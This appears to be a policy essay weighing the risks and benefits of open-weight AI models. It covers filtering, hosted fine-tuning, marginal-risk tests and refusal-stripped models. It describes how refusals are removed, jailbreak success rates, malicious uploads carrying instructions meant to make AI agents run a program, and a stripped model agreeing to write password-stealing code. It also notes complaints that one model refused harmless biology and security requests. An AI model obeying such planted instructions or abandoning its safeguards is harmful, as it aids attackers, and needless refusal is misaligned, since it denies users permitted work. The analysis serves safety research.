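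Filtering also seems to do little to prevent harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. Writing fake invoices for the fraudster is an example of going along with a harmful request.

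Even if a filter removes a subject cleanly, a capable model might look up what it is missing. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so it adds little. That was a fair reply for a model with 6.9 billion weights, but it is much less convincing for current models, which can read hundreds of papers, combine them and explain the result to a beginner. When a reader raised the same problem with GRAM, Roland and colleagues answered that a developer could monitor what people feed into the model, which is possible only with closed models. They added that working from supplied documents takes more computation than already knowing the subject. This is also true of open models, but it only slows misuse.

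A model might also work out missing knowledge from harmless material. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, and the protein models offer some evidence of it. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. At least in this field, related knowledge can therefore replace only some of what a filter removes.

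The largest language model in these tests is about a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and most of the studies measure how well a model predicts text rather than whether it can help someone do harm. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi, and Roland and colleagues all found that removal became more effective as models grew. But larger models are also better at reasoning from whatever knowledge remains, and none of the experiments used a model good enough at reasoning to test that.

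### Who can add it

Only the original developer can add this guardrail, and only before or during training. If a volunteer discovers after release that the model contains too much information about nerve agents, they can try to remove it through unlearning and publish the result, but people who want the information will keep the original. Open access helps outsiders build this guardrail less than it helps them build the other three kinds.

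Open weights do help in minor ways. O'Brien and colleagues used one open model to list the terms for their filter and fine-tuned another to check the suspicious documents. They also published their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can attack and compare the matched pair. A group with enough money to train from scratch, such as the one behind Apertus, could apply the same methods to its own model. But it would mainly need public training data, published code and a great deal of computing power, and a company can release a model's weights without providing any of these.

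## Comparison with closed models and with models already released

Whether a release makes guardrails easier to build or remove depends on what would have happened without it. The developer could have kept the model on its own servers and let customers adapt it there. If someone else has already published a comparable model, the release changes less than it seems to.

### What a closed provider keeps

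Keeping the weights private does not fully protect a model's refusals. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could also remove refusals from the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Those models are now old, so this is weak evidence about today's fine-tuning services.

Even then, the provider can delete the stripped model and screen later customers' training data more strictly.

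The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists monitoring, improving safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model among the options that only a closed developer keeps. But these options only help if providers use them, and the companies in Murphy and colleagues' tests had all of these options.

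### Fine-tuning on someone else's machines

Some benefits of open weights may be available without releasing the weights. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. The customer chooses the training data, the measure of error and the order of the training steps, while the company does the computing and keeps the weights.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that a service like Tinker captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. It also accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary access to a model. Thinking Machines profits from Tinker, so its claim about the benefits needs checking against the guardrails people have built.

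Customers could still train most custom behaviour into a hosted model. The hospital, for example, could train one to send questions about prescriptions to a pharmacist. Tinker's customers can write their own measure of error, so they could probably also reproduce the preference training that Maiya and colleagues used to give models a character. But the provider could refuse a constitution it disliked, which would matter to a group like the Apertus team.

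Developers could still build custom classifiers without released weights, by fine-tuning a hosted model. Thinking Machines' examples of defences built by fine-tuning include gpt-oss-safeguard and a model that the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest fine-tuned to find and fix software flaws. DynaGuard's builders could have trained it on a hosted model, but they could not then have given it away for other people to run on their own computers, and its users would have had to send their messages to the provider.

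Fine-tuning access does not by itself let a customer read activations, so it is not enough to build a probe. Nor would it have been enough to train UniGuard, which used the classifier's activations in training, or to do the research that traced refusals to a few directions. Thinking Machines treats access to a model's internals as a separate stage for vetted safety researchers. It writes that people understand how shallow refusals are "only because researchers could study open weights directly".

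The hospital would also lose privacy, because its training examples and its patients' messages would go to the provider. It could not count on keeping the model either, since the provider could cut off the hospital as easily as the fraudster. If the provider retired the model, the hospital would have to train a new one and retest its refusals. AISI lists a stable base that no provider can change or discontinue as one of the benefits of open weights.

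| What a builder wants | Closed model, ordinary access | Closed model, hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text classifier around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A classifier made by retraining a model | No | Yes, on the provider's servers | Yes |
| New trained behaviour | No, only instructions | Yes, if the provider allows it | Yes |
| A probe | No | Only if the provider adds access to activations | Yes |
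| Messages that stay in the building | No | No | Yes |
| A model nobody can withdraw | No | No | Yes |

Hosted fine-tuning therefore lets guardrail builders do much of what they have used open weights for, but it doesn't provide what the hospital wanted most. It seems best suited to the most capable models, because most guardrail builders can use smaller open-weight models.

### Releasing a model in stages

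Thinking Machines also sees hosted fine-tuning as a step on the way to releasing weights. Defenders need capable models to prepare their defences, but every increase in access also lets in more people who might misuse the model. The company proposes to widen access gradually:

1. Selected defenders use the model early, so that they can find and patch weaknesses.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protective tools.
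3. Vetted safety researchers study its internals.
4. The public uses it while the provider watches for misuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence from the earlier stages supports this.

The company does not regard the order as fixed or the last stage as guaranteed. Anthropic took the first step with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 by giving a small group of trusted organizations early access. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3, which it later released openly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was reason for caution.

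Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop a release. Competition is another problem. If a developer plans to spend four months on the early stages and a rival publishes a similar model two months in, defenders lose half their preparation time. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages have to move quickly, which leaves less time to learn from each one.

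### Marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both justified releases by arguing that the marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to existing risk, was small. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of an earlier Columbia Convening, summarizes their method in six steps, which can be applied to the fake hospital bills:

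1. Specify the threat. The fraudster sends patients emails demanding payment.
2. Establish the existing risk. He can already write such emails himself or with a closed model.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and patients who phone the billing office to check.
4. Find evidence of what open weights add. His emails might fool more people, or he might be able to send more of them for the same money.
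5. Ask how hard the addition is to defend against. Spam filters may or may not be able to keep up.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Releasing a model's weights probably adds little to the risk from ordinary fraudulent emails. It could add much more to the risk from pathogens, because few people can make one unaided and the defences are slow. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was too little research to measure the marginal risk properly for several kinds of misuse. They also thought that many disagreements arose because studies covered different steps of the risk assessment and made different assumptions.

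Developers now rely heavily on one of the baselines that NTIA named, which is comparison with open models that people can already download. A new model passes that comparison more easily each time someone publishes a stronger open model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed published assessment of this kind is the August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. They asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model with a computing budget of over a million dollars, assuming the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Before then, developers had usually tested whether the version they released would refuse harmful requests.

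OpenAI first made a helpful-only variant, which rarely refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. It then used its training methods to make the variant as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist material. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 practice challenges from security contests. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

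In biology, the researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with a helpful-only variant of OpenAI's closed model o3. On four tests that OpenAI ran, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was generally stronger than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but mostly by small margins. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

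The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing its time badly. It scored below o3 on every test. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level contest problems. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

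OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used these results in deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

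METR (2025), an outside organization, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 working days. The review was a useful check on the tests, but METR was not deciding whether OpenAI should release the model.

The study is good evidence about the gpt-oss release because few attackers could have trained the model better than OpenAI did. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, their specialist training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

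The comparison with o3 is also rather lenient because it uses a helpful-only version that was not available to the public. Wallace and colleagues treated that version as an upper limit on the help someone could get from the guarded o3 through jailbreaks. An open model slightly weaker than that limit could still give a criminal more help than the guarded o3 did in practice.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines made a similar assessment before it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. It tested them for dangerous knowledge and misuse, including with text, images and audio in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organizations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI checked whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the models might deceive people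 or sabotage their work.

The company also fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These variants did about as well as existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, since people could already download models at least as capable in these areas.

The company was clearly right to test helpful-only variants, but its post gives much less evidence than OpenAI's paper. The post contains no scores, and it describes training the variants to comply, not to get better at biology or hacking. So outsiders can learn more from it about what happens when someone removes Inkling's refusals than about what a well-funded attacker could turn the model into.

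Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customization, might make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible, because a model can add risk without being more capable than earlier ones, for example by being cheaper. AISI found that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

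### The gap behind the refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability a model's refusals conceal. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing the refusals. They multiplied two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

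Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers instead of refusing. The researchers multiply accuracy by compliance, and they use "safety gap" to mean the difference in this product before and after refusals are removed.

On biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing their refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, but models with their refusals removed complied with up to 95%. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance rate, going from 5% to 95% compliance would raise the largest model's score from about 0.04 to 0.81 and the smallest model's from about 0.03 to 0.52. The gap between the original and modified models' scores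 also widened with size in the Qwen family.

The real difference between small and large models may be greater than the difference in these scores, because always choosing the longest answer already scores 46% on the biology questions. Removing refusals also sometimes made ordinary answers worse, but did less damage in larger models.

The product is only a rough measure, because the two scores come from different questions. A model that answers harmless questions correctly may give poor instructions for making a weapon. The study also covers just two families of fairly old models. But the basic pattern is plausible and fits TamperBench's results for small and large models.

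The widening gap is a problem for any developer that tests only the guarded version of a model. If it releases a larger model each year and tests how often each one helps with harmful requests, the score stays near zero while the ability that someone could expose by removing the refusals keeps growing. Dombrowski and colleagues found no published tests of stripped models from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

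OpenAI and Thinking Machines avoided this mistake, but their conclusions still apply only to models of a certain strength at a certain time. Knowing that a new model is no worse than those people can already download is reassuring only if those models are not very dangerous. As models grow stronger, last year's model with its guardrails removed becomes a more dangerous baseline.

### Small steps

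A series of releases could each add little and together add a lot:

risk after n releases = R₀ + M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ

The marginal risks of individual releases can compound. If every release raised the total risk by 5%, then after 20 releases it would be about 2.7 times as high as before the first, although no single developer had done anything that looked important. Developers might not even detect the individual increases, because Wallace and colleagues report an uncertainty of several percentage points in some of their scores.

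Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and conclude that developers should also consider absolute risk. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object more strongly in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They call the comparison with existing models a "moving target" and say OpenAI applied it under its own rules, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

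One reply is that holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. Everyone loses the benefits of the withheld model, and a criminal uses the other one. This is a good reply when the two models are equal, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that is slightly more dangerous than the last one, which is the case the objection is about.

A better approach is to combine marginal risk with a fixed capability limit. OpenAI's question about "High" capability sets such a limit, because the answer does not depend on what other companies have released. If every developer refused to publish models above the limit, a series of small increases could not take open models past it. The risk at a given level of capability may also fall over time. Thinking Machines points out that a model it holds back today could become safer to release once defenders have patched their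 systems.

A limit only works if the developers of the strongest open models all follow it, because one company that ignores it can publish a model that everyone else then treats as the baseline. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. The objection seems decisive against using marginal risk alone. It is much weaker against a fixed limit that outsiders can check, but no such limit yet binds all the main developers.

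### How far behind open models are

The capability gap between open and closed models affects both comparisons. If open models are far behind, a new open model adds little to what closed models can already do, and defenders have time to prepare for the abilities open models will have next.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

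Other estimates depend on what people measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's findings over time, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the group's latest estimate for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers the length of tasks that models can complete. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

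| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
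| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Open models appear about four months further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more closely to well-known tests. If so, the shorter estimates in the table somewhat understate the gap.

A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% in a UK-US study of hacking, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The difference was large because closed models had improved unusually fast that spring.

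Open models have since caught up with part of that improvement. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reports that the open model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. AISI thinks open models' lag behind closed ones has stayed about the same while their hacking ability has risen. This is the problem with small steps again, since a constant lag does not keep the absolute risk constant when closed models are improving quickly.

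An open model that is less capable than closed models can still add risk, because no provider can intervene when someone misuses a downloaded model. In October, for example, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

The lag matters much less to most guardrail builders, who don't need the newest models. Those who want to study the newest abilities are worse off, but vetted access to closed models could help them.

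## What people have done with released models

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and many such models were still there in November (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the number of models modified by one method, editing the weights to suppress refusals, rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in 2026.

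Better tools probably explain much of the growth. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's guardrails used to take a senior data scientist, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. This is plausible for small models, but the largest open models need far more memory than such a laptop has.

The count is a poor measure of how many different altered models exist. People often publish the same model in several file formats, each as a separate entry. If ten people altered the same 50 models and published each in three formats, Hugging Face would list 1,500 entries based on only 50 originals. The count also leaves out models that people altered but never uploaded, and uploads without the usual labels. It is hard to say whether the count is too high or too low overall.

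The labels aren't always accurate either. One uploader says that his altered version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model from Z.ai, still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five malicious uploads that the security company Malspark found. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three contained text meant to make AI agents download and run a program. At least four of the five had names advertising a model without refusals, so the people most at risk were those looking for an altered model.

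### What the platform takes down

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It is less clear how this applies to a model that will answer anything because, as Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean someone designed it for an attack.

In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same uploader's other altered version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. It also left up models that other people openly advertised for hacking, including one whose makers said it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

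A rule about purpose is hard to enforce because a security tester and a thief can use the same file. If the platform judges purpose mainly by the name and description, an uploader can comply by rewriting them. Banning all models that don't refuse requests would be easier to enforce, but it would also remove the ones researchers use.

Hugging Face acted more consistently against the trojans and hidden instructions, and had disabled all five uploads by 29 November. But that day Cornelißen found one of the malicious files still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where its page showed 173 downloads. People who had already downloaded any of the five files also still had their copies.

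Takedowns of altered models can still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is different. Takedowns may become less effective, though. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms start removing altered models.

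### Who wants a model that never refuses

The same developer says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he can't see what people do with models on their own computers. But some of the demand clearly is legitimate. Woodward accepts that security professionals can use these models to investigate vulnerabilities. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, an American research centre on counterterrorism, told NPR that police could use one to simulate possible attacks. The builders of UniGuard, the small text classifier, used an uncensored model to write some of their training data, so a download that looks like evidence of guardrail removal may have helped someone build a guardrail.

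Michigan Public also reports that several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models. It describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which someone asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. The exchange is evidence that criminals know about such tools, but it doesn't show that the first user tried the tool or that anybody lost money. A scammer might also have managed with a closed model and careful wording.

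Experts disagree about whether the benefits of stripped models outweigh the risks. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks they don't. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction helped make the removal method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a way to let people customize a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

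Even an exact count of downloads would not settle this. The number of people whom an altered model helps to do harm is roughly

people helped = D · u · m · a

The number of people a released model helps to do harm can be estimated as D × u × m × a, where D is the number of people who download the model, u is the share of them who use it, m is the share of those users who mean harm, and a is the share of the harmful users who could not have got the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100,000 people download altered models and half of them use what they download. If one user in 1,000 means harm and half of those had no alternative, the models help 25 people to do harm. If one user in 20 means harm, they help 1,250. Platforms can estimate D, but m and a matter just as much and are mostly guesswork. The formula also treats all harms alike, although one person with a pathogen could do more harm than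 1,000 people with fake invoices.

### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism tested how readily models help with terrorist activity and published the results in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open. The questions covered 26 kinds of misuse, such as making weapons and avoiding detection. The testers asked each question once, with no jailbreak or follow-up, and varied the stated purpose. Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

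Two of the open models were altered versions that anyone could download from public sites.

| Test condition | Requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| All models, openly harmful purpose | 17% |
| All models, research given as the purpose | 42% |
| First altered model | 89% |
| Second altered model | 100% |

Removing the guardrails made these two models much more willing to help, though two models are a small sample. A person using an ordinary model could get part of the same effect by claiming to be a researcher, which takes no technical skill.

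Among unaltered models, whether the weights were open mattered less. Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and MiniMax, an open model from China, was close behind. This helps the hospital, because its patients can't alter the model on its server. It also means an open model's weak refusals sometimes come from the developer's choices rather than from releasing the weights.

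The organization also tested the common objection that terrorists could find the same information online. It used a program to run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

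These results suggest that NTIA's 2024 finding, that no model gave more help with such weapons than the internet, is out of date. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer test includes explosives, which NTIA's finding did not cover. A single answer is enough for a model to count towards the 15, so the figure doesn't show how often a would-be attacker would get useful help.

Comparing altered models with search engines may also miss part of the danger. Hunter worries more about the encouragement these models give than about the information, and told NPR that some respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb. An isolated person could find that more persuasive than a page of search results. The concern is reasonable, but it rests on demonstrations, not on attacks that investigators traced to a model's encouragement.

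All of this evidence comes from testers and demonstrations, not from terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism tracks real cases, and by July it had listed more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI had served as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals cover AI tools in general, so they don't show how many attackers used an open model or an altered one. They also don't show how many of the deaths would have happened without AI.

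Michigan Public reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who said he had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. This is the most direct evidence here that a terrorist sympathizer has sought out a model without guardrails. But it rests on his own boast, which, even if true, doesn't show whether the answers were correct or whether an ordinary model would have refused to answer.

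Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do, because terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. The director of Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model with its guardrails removed, running on a private computer, is that kind of technology, and that no provider can log its use or cut it off. His argument is convincing for small models, which are cheap to run, but weaker for the most capable ones, which need either expensive machines or a host that could log their use.

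### Abuse imagery

The evidence of actual harm is much stronger for images than for text. Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Their sources include 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed.

The IWF's analysts study material that offenders have already shared, including on the dark web, so their findings are evidence of crimes rather than of what a model might do in a test. The images are themselves illegal and leave a trace that investigators can find, whereas a bomb-making answer on a private laptop leaves no comparable trace. The better evidence for images therefore doesn't by itself mean that altered text models do less harm. The IWF also can't count images that offenders keep to themselves,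 so its findings are more reliable about which tools offenders use than about the total number of images.

Altering the models seems to have made a difference here, but not mainly by removing refusals. Casper and colleagues describe models that people fine-tuned and shared specifically for harmful uses. Such fine-tuning can teach an image model to produce material it previously produced badly or not at all.

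Open weights mattered here because they let offenders retrain the models and run them where no provider could see. People have also made such images with closed products such as popular chatbots, according to Michigan Public.

Hosting platforms also matter for abuse imagery, because a person who alters an image model can use them to share it with people who could not have made it themselves. In June 2026 Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker wrote his report for, found that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures.

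This evidence supports two premises of the case against open weights, that people who mean harm will alter models and that altering them is easy enough that they can. It is weak evidence about whether criminals will also alter text models to help them make weapons or break into computers. Image offenders want something an ordinary model won't produce, and they can see at once whether the altered model works. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may not know whether the model's answer is right until much later, if ever.

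### A company that sells access to a stripped model

On 31 August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company advertises it for offensive hacking, attacking systems to test their defences, and testing AI agents. The company says it left the model's other abilities unchanged, but this claim needs independent testing because removing refusals sometimes damages a model.

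According to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company runs the altered model itself and sells access over the internet. Customers can't download the weights. As the deployer, the company can set its own limits. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

Like the hospital, the startup took an open model whose rules did not suit it and replaced some of them with its own. Most people would prefer the hospital's choices, but open weights give both the same freedom. Wright does not mention a feature that lets the startup's customers write rules. A customer could still put a separate classifier around its own product, for example to stop a security tool from attacking computers outside an agreed list.

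There is demand for models without guardrails. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. In July, closed models likewise would not help Hugging Face analyse an attack. A security company that tests its clients' networks has good reason to pay for a model that doesn't refuse.

But the service also helps people who have neither the skill to remove a large model's guardrails nor the machines to run it. Tech Against Terrorism had warned in July that the size of the biggest models would stop being a barrier once someone offered one as a hosted service with its guardrails removed. It expected such a service to come from a country with permissive laws, but within weeks an American company was offering one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US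 companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

In October the company launched a cheaper stripped model, based on one from DeepSeek. Wright (2026) also reported the launch, and noted that the news site TechCrunch had tested the company's AI in September. The AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords from a web browser and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. Wright does not describe any crimes committed using the service.

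The company could reduce the risk by checking who its customers are and watching for misuse, as Tech Against Terrorism wants companies that host stripped models to do. Instead, it advertises that it does not keep customers' prompts or the model's responses. That appeals to a security firm handling a client's secrets, but it makes misuse much harder to investigate.

It isn't clear how much removing the safeguards added. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. So a patient criminal could have got a good deal of help from GLM-5.3 without altering it. The version without safeguards mainly saves effort and makes the results more predictable.

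Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and opposes some of its methods, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but that defenders can also benefit from it. In their tests, the model wrote working attacks for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. They think governments and criminals will probably use models like it to cause harm. This forecast is fairly convincing, but it is based on the model's abilities rather than on evidence that anyone has already done so.

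### How many deployers use open guardrails

The natural comparison with 6,500 altered models would be the number of deployers that run open safety tools, but the evidence on adoption so far is mostly examples. ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open-source safety tools for online services, set up a model community when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that reads a site's own policy. People who moderate websites can use the community to compare how they use open models.

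The community shows that people outside the big developers are interested in open guardrails, but it doesn't show how many hospitals, schools or shops run a classifier today. The DynaGuard, UniGuard and SingGuard papers report how accurately the tools classify text, but not whether anyone has installed them. Complaints at the Columbia Convening about poor guidance suggest that adoption was uneven in 2024, though they are weaker evidence than a survey would be.

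Download counts wouldn't show how much people use released models as guardrails, for much the same reasons as with altered models. Suppose a hospital downloads gpt-oss-safeguard once and uses it to check 10,000 messages a day for a year, or 3.65 million in total. A student downloads it five times for a class project and then deletes it. The student adds five times as much to the count as the hospital. Downloads of gpt-oss-120b are an even worse measure of guardrail use, since they don't show what each deployer put around the model.

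Hosting companies could produce better figures. Many people use open models through them, and a host can see which customers send their traffic through a classifier it offers. It could publish the share without revealing anyone's messages. That figure would miss classifiers that customers run on their own machines, and it would leave out deployers like the hospital, which chose an open model to avoid using a host. A survey could reach some of those deployers.

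The number of deployers running a classifier would still not measure how much harm it prevents. When the hospital's classifier sends a message about self-harm to a nurse and the patient gets help, there is no incident to report. Misuse sometimes leads to an arrest or a stolen account, so comparing reported crimes with reported successes makes guardrails look less useful than they are. Counting every blocked message as a success would overstate their usefulness, because many are false alarms, and most people who ask an alarming question never act on it.

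The hospital could get a better estimate by testing its assistant on stored messages, with and without the classifier, and having doctors review the answers. That would show how many dangerous answers the classifier stops, but not how many patients would have followed them.
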